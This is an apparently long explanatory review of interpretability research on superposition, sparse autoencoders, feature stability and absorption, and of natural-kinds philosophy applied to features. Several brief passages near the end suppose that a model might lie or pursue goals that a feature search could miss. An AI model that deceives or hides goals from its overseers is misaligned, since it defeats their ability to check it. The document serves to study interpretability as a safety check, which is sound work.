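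A network might have to track whether a text is in Latin, whether it is about chess, and whether it is a recipe, using a layer of two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an arrangement in which three features are directions of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The Latin direction could have the weights (1, 0), the chess direction (−0.5, 0.87) and the recipe direction (−0.5, −0.87).

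A Latin text sets the two activations to (1, 0). A later layer reads each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's weights and adding up the results. This gives 1 for Latin but −0.5 for both chess and cooking, even though the text involves neither. Researchers call these false readings interference. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the interference and leaves 1, 0 and 0. The same happens with a text that is only about chess or only a recipe, so the two neurons store three features without error.

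The readings are wrong when contents occur together. A Latin recipe sets the activations to (0.5, −0.87), the sum of its two directions. Latin and recipe then each read only 0.5, while chess reads −1, which becomes 0. A more sophisticated procedure could work out the correct values from the same two numbers if it assumed that at least one content was absent. A Latin recipe for a chessboard cake sets the activations to (0, 0), so all three features read 0. No procedure could correct this error, because a text with none of the three contents produces the same activations.

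The disadvantage of sharing therefore depends on how often the contents occur together. In the table, each content occurs independently of the others, always with a strength of 1. The last two columns compare sharing with giving Latin and chess a neuron each and treating recipes as always absent.

| How often each content occurs | Texts misread, among those with at least one content | Average squared error when three features share | Average squared error when the network drops recipes |
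|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.56 | 0.5 |

When each content occurs in 1% of texts, sharing produces less than a sixtieth of the error, and it remains the better choice until that figure reaches about 46%. Sparsity, the rarity of each content, keeps the error from sharing low. Most of what a language model might usefully represent is rare, since very few texts mention any given town or chemical.

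Real layers are also much wider than the one in the example. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example, so one active feature hardly disturbs the others. But the disturbances add up when many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues cite a mathematical result on how wide a layer must be for fixed weighted sums to read every feature to within a set error. The width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the number stored, so a layer can store a huge number of features if few are active together.

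Finding a polysemantic neuron does not show that a network uses superposition. In the invented layer described earlier, both neurons responded to language and to politeness, but the layer had only two features and their directions, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), were perpendicular, so neither interfered with the other. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher would have to list more features than the layer has dimensions and show that a stated type of readout recovers all of them to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any of the real networks in their review. Cammarata doubts that superposition explains polysemantic neurons, but nobody has yet measured superposition directly.

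### How a sparse autoencoder works

The wheel example started from known directions. With a trained network, researchers have only the activations and must work out from them which directions the network uses. To do this, they train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes the basic version.

The researchers first run a large amount of text through the network and record a layer's activations at each token. The autoencoder receives one of these lists of numbers at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature on a long list. For each feature it takes a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Most features should come out at zero. In the second half, the decoder, every feature has its own direction of length 1. The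 decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset, to give a reconstruction of the original list. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to reduce the loss:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the number λ sets its weight.

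The two-neuron layer shows why the penalty matters. Suppose an autoencoder receives the layer's activations for texts with one content each. Its features could be the three spokes, or four directions along the neurons' axes: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Either list can reconstruct the activations perfectly. But a chess text, at (−0.5, 0.87), needs one spoke with an activation of 1, or two axis directions with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty is therefore lower for the spokes, and nothing else in the loss favours them. The method can find the right directions here because the contents rarely occur together. If they usually occurred together, the same penalty could favour the wrong directions.

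The penalty also shrinks activations. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the chess text is lowest when the feature's activation is 0.9 instead of 1, because the penalty falls by 0.02 while the squared error rises by only 0.01. Later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero, or by learning a separate threshold for each feature.

Researchers still have to choose how many features the list contains and how many may be active at once. If Latin recipes are common, a longer list might include a separate direction for them, since the autoencoder could then represent them with one active feature instead of two. This is one reason autoencoders of different widths produce different features, and why an autoencoder with 30 million features does not show that the model has 30 million. Shi and colleagues report that with too few active features, an autoencoder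 merges contents that tend to occur together, and that with too many, it can learn other mixtures that correspond to nothing in particular.

Bricken and colleagues chose this method partly because it is weak. It computes each feature with one weighted sum followed by a cut-off, which makes it about as powerful as a layer of the network. Older methods search for the best combination of features separately for each input, so they might find features that the network itself cannot extract.

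### From toy models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Three studies led by Anthropic established this approach between 2022 and 2024. The word "monosemantic" meant something slightly different in each.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether superposition arises in training without being built in. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. Each number stood for one content and was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on more important contents counted for more. With five contents and a middle layer two numbers wide, a network whose contents were always present stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the contents were rarely present, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

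In a version with 20 features and a layer five numbers wide, the less important features were the first to share dimensions. They formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, then more complicated shapes as the features became rarer. In a network without the final step that replaces negative numbers with zero, features never shared dimensions, however rare they were, because the network could not remove the interference.

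In this study, a monosemantic neuron was one that responded to a single content. The researchers could check this exactly because they had made up the contents themselves. They could not do so for real networks, and they warned that it was very unclear how far their results would apply to them. They did not settle on a definition of a feature, but they roughly had in mind a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network.

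In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a real but very small language model, with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

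They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contents, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for the first content, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two contents, the model always has to split its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two contents. This is a third explanation for polysemantic neurons, besides superposition and Cammarata's gradual growth. Even when superposition is impossible, a model can reach a lower loss with a neuron that responds to several contents than with one that responds to a single content.

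They then trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. For features with clearly defined contents, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they calculated how strongly the feature's activity indicated that kind of text. They also examined how each feature affected the model's predictions. This second test is more convincing because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, so its loss did not require a feature that is active on Arabic text to also make Arabic tokens more likely to come next.

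They called a feature "monosemantic" if a single description covered the inputs that activated it and agreed with its effects. Monosemanticity had also become a matter of degree, since they claimed only that the features were more monosemantic than the neurons. They left open whether the model was really composed of these features or whether the features were a convenient description of it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, never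 active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

The choice of the residual stream matters for the dispute about neurons because the stream has no neurons. Even if nearly every neuron in a model had one clear meaning, researchers studying the residual stream would still need a way to find directions in it.

Templeton and colleagues accepted an interpretation of a feature only if the content was reliably present when the feature was active, and if changing the feature's activation changed the model's behaviour to match. To check the first condition, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score passages from 0 to 3 by how well they fitted the feature's description. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. This is good evidence that the feature's content was the bridge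 and not a few words that often occur near its name.

The researchers chose features with clear meanings for these detailed tests, so the results do not show how good a typical feature was. Other features represented things such as sarcasm, errors in code or deception, for which nobody has a set of correct answers. The team also cautioned that a feature for lying may show only that the model represents the concept, not that it tends to lie. Two years earlier, researchers could check claims of "monosemanticity" against known answers, but such claims now depended partly on another language model's judgement.

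### Features that form curves

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction and can only become more or less active. This suits content that is present or absent, or that varies in strength, better than it suits a year or a temperature. Years and temperatures take many values that the network has to distinguish, and neighbouring values have similar implications. Networks often represent such quantities along a curve. Llama, for example, places numbers on circles.

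In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first online October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text with a fixed line width, the model can start new lines in the right places. It receives only a list of tokens, so it can't see when a line is full, as people can. It has to count the characters in the current line, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

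When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six directions were enough to capture 95% of its variance. A weighted sum of the activations accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, but this doesn't show that the count lies along a single direction. A weighted sum can also track the count along a curve that climbs steadily, as a spiral staircase does.

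A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without very large activations or many dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie so close together that noise would blur neighbouring ones, or stretch out to very large activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

The curve also makes comparison easier. The width of earlier lines of text has its own curve, and some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other. The positions on the two curves then line up when the current line is slightly short of the full width, which signals that its end is near. If the two quantities lay along straight lines instead, the same operation would only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking any particular point.

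Gurnee and colleagues had first seen the character count as a set of separate features, which they found using a 10-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features each cover part of the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges become wider as the count rises. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count falls between them. A reconstruction from the ten features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

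Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher who found only one of the ten features might label it "about 45 characters into the line" without noticing that it was part of a counter. Dividing the counter into ten features also creates extra pieces and connections, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". But the ten features first led them to suspect a curve, and they say that the geometric approach is resource-intensive and works best when one already knows which quantity to look for.

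They ablated the six-dimensional subspace as a whole, which had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, they replaced the activity in this subspace with its average for other character counts, and the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. These tests show that the model uses the subspace to decide where lines end, but they do not show that the curve is a better unit than the ten features, because the features lie almost entirely in the same subspace.

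Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours. Colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the centre for one value to the centre for the next, the model's answers changed gradually too.

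An autoencoder can represent such a shape in two ways. The same few features can be active for every value, with their proportions giving the position, as two coordinates locate any point on a circle. Or each feature can cover its own stretch of the shape, as with the character count. On artificial data with known shapes, autoencoders came closest to the first arrangement when about four features were active at once. With fewer, they broke the shapes into fragments, and with more, many redundant features responded to the same stretch. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a disorderly mixture of the two. Shi and colleagues report that most of the autoencoders represented calendar years with some features for the decade and others for the last digit, so 1987 might activate one feature for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7.

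This matters when changing a model's behaviour through a single feature. Increasing one feature moves the activations in a straight line, which soon takes them off the curve and into a region that the model may never normally enter. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains some of the disappointing results. To recover the whole shape, they group features by which tend to be active together and which exclude one another. In Llama, this separated the features for colours, days and temperatures, but comparing the features' directions did not.

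A neat curve can still be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-2 small represented the months as a clean circle but answered only 10 of 144 questions about months correctly. Llama also represents the months as a circle, but does not use it when adding six months to August. A circle also may not be a single feature, because a model can produce one by compressing twelve separate but correlated features into a few dimensions.

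### What a good reconstruction shows

If an autoencoder accounts for most of the variance in a layer, a few of its directions, in the right amounts, add up to something close to the layer's activations. Showing that these directions are the network's own features takes further evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that people make about features, each of which needs its own evidence.

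| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about a content | Some readout predicts the content better than a guess made without the activations |
| The content can be read accurately | A stated type of readout reaches a stated accuracy |
| These directions are the ones the network uses to store its features | They match known directions, apart from order, sign and scale |
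| The reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same after the swap |
| The network uses the feature | Changing it changes behaviour by the proposed route |
| The features explain the computation | They predict the results of new interventions |

A low reconstruction error supports none of these on its own. This is clearest for the third claim, which researchers can test on artificial data. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which the data came from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two common designs, each with 3,200 features, accounted for about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the known directions had a close match among their features. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the failure was avoidable, but no one could have detected it from the 67% figure alone.

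The same team also tested autoencoders on real models after fixing their directions at random values, or nearly fixing them, and training the rest. On a test of how accurately written descriptions predict a feature's activity, these scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right. But frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones on a more demanding test, which measured whether editing a few features could control how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence.

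Researchers can use board games to check a network's features against known facts. A model that has learned to predict chess moves from transcripts needs to keep track of the pieces, and researchers know where every piece is. Simple probes recovered the board's properties with a score of 0.98 out of 1, whereas the best individual features from autoencoders scored 0.48. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11, so the features had captured something the model had learned, but much less than its activations contained.

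Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for behaviour. In one language model, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 features clustered around a single direction with very high variance, while an autoencoder also trained to preserve the model's output had two. Ablating that direction after the first token of a text barely changed the model's output.

The opposite also happens. In another experiment, researchers divided the activity for a concept into two parts. The first was a combination of 16 directions, chosen from those that most directly affect which words the model produces, and typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. The second was everything else. They asked the model to name members of a category. Replacing the first part with the same part from another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the second part did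 so in only 5%. In principle, an autoencoder could lose the part that most affected the answers and still account for more than 90% of the variance.

Researchers who trace a model's steps through such features therefore usually keep the reconstruction error in their calculations as an extra term. This makes the totals correct but leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that part can be important. In one study, removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupted the traced computation.

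When researchers can name a content in advance, they can usually detect it better with a probe trained on labelled examples than with one built from autoencoder features. Shi and colleagues review comparisons in which probes trained on labels did better on average, even when the labels were scarce or unreliable. An autoencoder's advantage is that it can suggest contents nobody thought to name, which a search for unexpected behaviour requires, but the comparisons did not measure how well it does this.

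## Deciding whether a feature is a natural kind

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features whether or not they match divisions in the network's activity. To call one of those features real, a researcher needs some idea of what makes a grouping real. Philosophers have worked on that question for almost two centuries under the heading of natural kinds, and their answers suggest checks that a researcher can carry out.

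### Essences, clusters and causes

In the 1840s, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill asked how a natural classification differs from an arbitrary one. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, recounts their answer. The members of a good category share properties that go together with many other properties, so we can make general statements about the category that turn out to be true. (Mill wrote only of "kinds". John Venn later used the phrase "natural kinds" and credited Mill with it.)

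Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a stricter account in the 1970s, on which the members of a kind share an essence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the kind. For example, every atom with 79 protons is gold, and no other atom is. The account works well for chemical elements but badly for living things. Kripke and Putnam applied it to tigers and beech trees, taking a shared genetic code as the essence. But Buckner, in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, points out that natural selection depends on inherited differences between members of a species, and that biologists keep finding forms halfway between species.

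Richard Boyd's looser account treats a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some common cause keeps them together. A three-legged tiger without stripes is still a tiger, because the same processes of breeding and inheritance produced it. The cause can also lie outside the members. For example, some harmless animals imitate dangerous ones only roughly, and Buckner cites a study that explains this by how predators learn which prey to avoid. Boyd (1991) observed that philosophers of science had come to apply the theory of natural kinds to almost every sort of kind except the most clearly arbitrary.

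Khalidi loosens the account further, describing kinds as "nodes in causal networks". A property, or a small group of properties, marks a kind if it has systematic causal connections with other properties. No single mechanism has to hold the group together, and the properties can concern what a thing is made of, what it does or how it relates to other things. Khalidi also allows kinds among artificial things, including AI systems, and regards them as no less real than kinds in nature.

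The essence account is hard to apply to features. A feature is a direction, which is a list of weights, and a curve detector in a second network would have different weights even if it did the same job. The two detectors could still be activated by the same things and have the same effects. Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts are therefore more useful to a researcher.

### When one kind shades into another

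Buckner raises a problem for any account that relies on similarity among the members of a kind. Several populations of gulls live in a ring around the Arctic. Each can interbreed with its neighbours, but the populations at the two ends of the chain look different and cannot interbreed with each other. Even complete knowledge of gulls would not settle where to divide the ring into species.

Buckner calls this transitional gradation. It becomes a serious problem when there are many intermediate cases and the process that produces them is central to the science, because then nobody can set them aside as noise. Buckner expects this wherever learning modifies something gradually, and argues for it in the case of human concepts. Training a neural network also involves many small modifications.

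In Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counter, for example, ten features covered overlapping stretches of the count, and another autoencoder might have divided the same range into eight or fifteen. Buckner, however, distinguishes cases in which the intermediate forms all come from one underlying structure, adjusted in different ways, from cases in which the underlying structures also shade into one another. The counter seems to be the first sort, because a single curve underlies all ten features, and so the curve is a better candidate for a kind than any of the ten. But if a neuron has gradually taken on one neighbouring content after another, as Cammarata describes, there may be no better candidate underneath.

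### Is the content a kind, or the feature?

Researchers who report a feature for cats or for anger can easily confuse whether the model has a clear feature with whether cats or anger are a kind in the world. Biologists can say whether cats are a kind, and psychologists disagree about anger. Buckner reports that large studies found no sharp boundary between ordinary unhappiness and depressive disorders. A language model could still have a clear feature for depression, or for witches, because it learned from people who use those words.

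The other question is whether the feature itself belongs to a kind that a science of neural networks should recognise. A witch feature could qualify if it had regular causes and effects inside the network, while a gold feature could fail if, for instance, it appeared in one run of an autoencoder but not in others. Khalidi draws a similar distinction for humans, arguing that a psychological category can be sound without matching any single brain structure.

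### Three checks on a feature

A feature should first support predictions about cases that weren't used to find or label it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed this test when it responded to pictures of the bridge, even though its autoencoder was trained only on text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a possible failure in its title. The two words share their first four letters, but what one learns about coffee doesn't apply to coffins.

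On Khalidi's account, a feature should also have effects of its own. This adds to Freiesleben's functional-role condition the requirement that the change in behaviour come from that feature and not from another that overlaps with it. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 with publicly available autoencoders. They found features and used them to alter the model's output, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the context and how much they changed the feature. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

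The third check is whether the feature survives a change of method. If a grouping reflects the structure of the network, researchers should find it again after changing the random starting weights, the length of the feature list, the number of features that may be active at once, or the text. A failure is ambiguous because the method may be at fault. Finding the feature again is evidence only if the runs really differed. For example, one team matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but every autoencoder in the collection they used had started from the same random seed, which probably made the features easier to match. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the apparent stability of one autoencoder design came from a shared starting point.

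### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to make the total similarity as high as possible. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) each time.

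Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The choice of 0.7 as the similarity cut-off matters less than it might, because the pairs tended to be either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

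Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when used to pick out the passages that activated the feature. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Features that appeared under more seeds had better descriptions on average, but a clear description is not enough to show that another run would find the same feature.

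Unmatched features may also matter less in the network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable features have weak effects and respond mainly to rare details of wording and form.

The title of that paper suggests another way to read the 30%. If one autoencoder finds two perpendicular directions and a second finds the same pair rotated by 60 degrees within their plane, each direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its partner, so neither counts as shared. But both pairs span the same plane, so ablating the whole plane would have the same effect in either case. *PhysSAE* (2026) found a related pattern in networks that solve equations from physics. Features matched poorly across autoencoder seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but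 a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks. In such cases the natural kind may be the subspace, and the individual features may be only one choice of coordinates for it.

The 30% for Llama also varies with the design of the autoencoder and how it is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, with shorter lists of features and with the older type of autoencoder that penalises the sum of the activations. *Aligned Training* describes a modified training method that substantially raised stability in autoencoders with 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful division of a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses. Their results show that a single run doesn't produce such a list. The list could still exist,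 because training can settle into many different solutions even if one is better than the rest.

### Longer lists

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long enough list of features would contain canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

A test of completeness inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added new information. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the insertion duplicated it. The test compared two autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger one, 657 features had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's reconstruction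 error was 2.7 on text where that feature was inactive and 3.3 where it was active, an increase about twice as large as the larger autoencoder's. So the smaller autoencoder was missing some information entirely.

The larger lists also contained composite features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can describe a blue square using two of them, blue and square. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours this, as it favoured a separate direction for Latin recipes, although the longer list contains no new information and hides that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

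Leask and colleagues looked for real composites by training a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions instead of on the network's activations. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These parts resembled features from smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

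However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. A feature for Einstein may therefore include something specific to Einstein that no sum of general features captures, as one would expect of a particular person. The second autoencoder also had its own list length and sparsity setting, so there is no more reason to think "scientist" is indivisible than to think "Einstein" is. Leask and colleagues, who studied only two language models, recommend trying several lengths and choosing the one that suits the task.

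### The word "short"

A more troubling failure is hard to see from the examples that activate a feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a task with known answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. One feature in a 16,000-feature autoencoder seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active for most of them but not for "short", even though the model could identify the word's first letter.

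A second feature, which responded to forms of the word "short", had absorbed part of the first, more general feature and contributed S in its place. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the first feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much S. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. This large effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from its direction before ablating it.

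This happens because of the sparsity penalty. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to be active. If their directions are perpendicular and each activation is 1, the penalty counts 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activity with an activation of 1.41. The general feature can then stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one occurred only together with another.

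Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a broad feature divides into narrower ones that are still easy to recognise. In another autoencoder, the letter L had one feature for the capital and one for lower case, and someone interested in the letter can use both. Absorption leaves exceptions that a researcher would not expect from the feature's label and will not notice by looking only at the strongest examples. A feature that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature.

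Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common when the autoencoder had a longer list of features and when fewer of them were active at once. A probe trained on labelled words detected the first letter better than any single feature did, so the network does represent "starts with S" in a general way, even though the autoencoder has no reliable feature for it.

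### Do features form families?

If general and specific contents both matter, an autoencoder should represent both and keep them consistent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that requires. A general feature, such as one for tennis, should cover more than the specific features below it, and those specific features should resemble one another. Whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, usually at least as strongly. An image that activates "tennis" should also often activate a more specific feature.

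Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of autoencoder on the activity of image models. In a standard design, about a third of the features already fell into sensible families. But most designs produced only about two levels, and the activations were often inconsistent. Even when a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general one tended to respond more weakly when the specific one responded more strongly, which they call soft absorption. Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder did not solve the problem. One design made its general and specific features active together, as intended, but the supposedly specific features were often no more specific than the general ones.

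The main results were similar for three different image models, which suggests that the problem came mostly from how the autoencoders were trained. One of the better designs did produce deeper families, including one that runs from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs.

### A theory that predicts which features survive

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued that unstable features are compatible with a true underlying list. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, that the directions differ enough to work out which are present, and that every combination of K directions occurs with varied enough strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list of the same length can describe every activation exactly using at most K directions at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes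 use at least 2K.

They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then have to call a tree on its own a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Having separate words for trees and sidewalks is better in the long run.

The blue square example and the theorem seem to conflict because they make different assumptions. In the example, the nine composite features needed only one active feature where the six basic ones needed two. The composites work perfectly if colour and shape always have the same strength. But if an activation can be strongly blue and only faintly square, a single direction cannot represent every mixture of the two. Whether the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how freely the strengths of the properties it represents vary, which researchers would have to measure.

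According to a second theorem, an autoencoder whose list is too short should still recover the most common true features, as long as each occurs often enough compared with everything that doesn't fit on the list. Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Many features in a short list should reappear in all longer ones. Autoencoders trained on different text should share features that are common in both. And a general feature that disappears as the list grows should eventually come back.

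They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers so that a computer can compare texts. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features. The table shows their results alongside those of Paulo and Belrose.

| What differed between the autoencoders | Model | Features with a match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, with 32,768 features each | Pythia-160M | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
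| Seed, with 131,000 features each | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Length: 4,096 features against all five longer lists | Two embedding models | 69% and 73% | Peng and colleagues |
| Training text, with 16,384 features each | Embedding models | 26–59% | Peng and colleagues |

The figures are less contradictory than they look. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is 2% of a list of 131,072, so a small set of common features could survive every change while most of a long list differed from one seed to the next. Paulo and Belrose also used a different test, requiring a match in both the encoder and the decoder, whereas Peng and colleagues compared decoder directions. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead, 60% and 66% of the features survived.

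The researchers found examples of the third prediction, which is the most surprising. In the autoencoder with 512 features, one feature for texts that begin with "a" was active for 96% of those that begin with "ab". With 2,048 features, the figure was 24%, because narrower features were active instead. With 131,072, it was back to 95%. But the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active features as the largest ones. The features may have split mainly because the limit on active features was too tight. If so, adding more features without relaxing that limit would not bring the general feature back.

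This is the best evidence so far that some features are more than by-products of a method, because the theory made risky predictions that were mostly right. But the evidence comes from embedding models. Nobody has yet run the same tests on the residual stream of a language model, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption everywhere. Survival across list lengths also doesn't establish the theory's starting assumption that everything in the activations is a sum of such features.

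### Is there one true list?

That assumption, combined with the idea that each feature has one clear content, leads to what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of such features, so a complete list of them would be a complete description. A weaker version is only that networks represent many contents as directions, which almost nobody disputes. The difference matters for safety because an incomplete list of features cannot guarantee, for example, that a model would never lie. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might list every feature in a model and so be able to check for such guarantees.

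Lewis Smith, whose example of coloured shapes Leask and colleagues borrow, has argued against the strong version. Smith doubts that the world divides into simple contents. Even a seemingly simple dog feature raises the question of whether greyhounds should have their own feature or be a variation on the dog one. An autoencoder with no limit on its number of features could assign a separate one to every activation it had received, and the resulting list would capture them all perfectly without explaining anything.

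Smith's other objections would hold even if the contents were simple. A program may count how often it has repeated a step. This count is a real part of the computation but needn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so someone who labels features by the texts that activate them might never recognise it. A system can also behave as if it followed a rule or pursued a goal without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer a move because it searched thousands of continuations, in which case no single internal item contains the reason. A search through features could miss such a goal, but it would still be useful for finding the dangers that a model does represent.

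Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network. They draw a comparison with biologists, who study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level. On this view, feature splitting is not a problem, because a broad feature and its narrower parts can serve different purposes, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception. Philosophers have defended a similar position about kinds in general, called promiscuous realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* covers it alongside the essence and cluster accounts, using psychiatric categories as an example.

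Pluralism explains splitting well, because whether to use one feature for the letter L or two depends on what one wants to know. It explains the other failures less well. It is hard to think of an explanatory purpose that calls for "starts with S, except for short", and changing the random seed doesn't change one's purpose. Someone who accepts several divisions of a network still needs the three checks to reject bad ones.

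Peng and colleagues' results fit a position between the two. Different autoencoders seem to find the same directions for common contents, so it makes sense to ask whether a method has identified those directions correctly. Thousands of rarer features change with the seed, and nobody has shown that there is a right answer for them. A researcher who reports one of these rarer features can reasonably say that it helped to predict or change the model's behaviour, but would need more evidence to say that it reflects a division in the network itself.

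### Groupings that people do not use

Many features have contents that people recognise, which may suggest that networks pick out the same kinds we do. Ronge and colleagues mention a strong version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which cognitive systems in general converge on concepts similar to ours. Peng and colleagues suggest that people and networks may share concepts because both describe the world with a few active concepts at a time.

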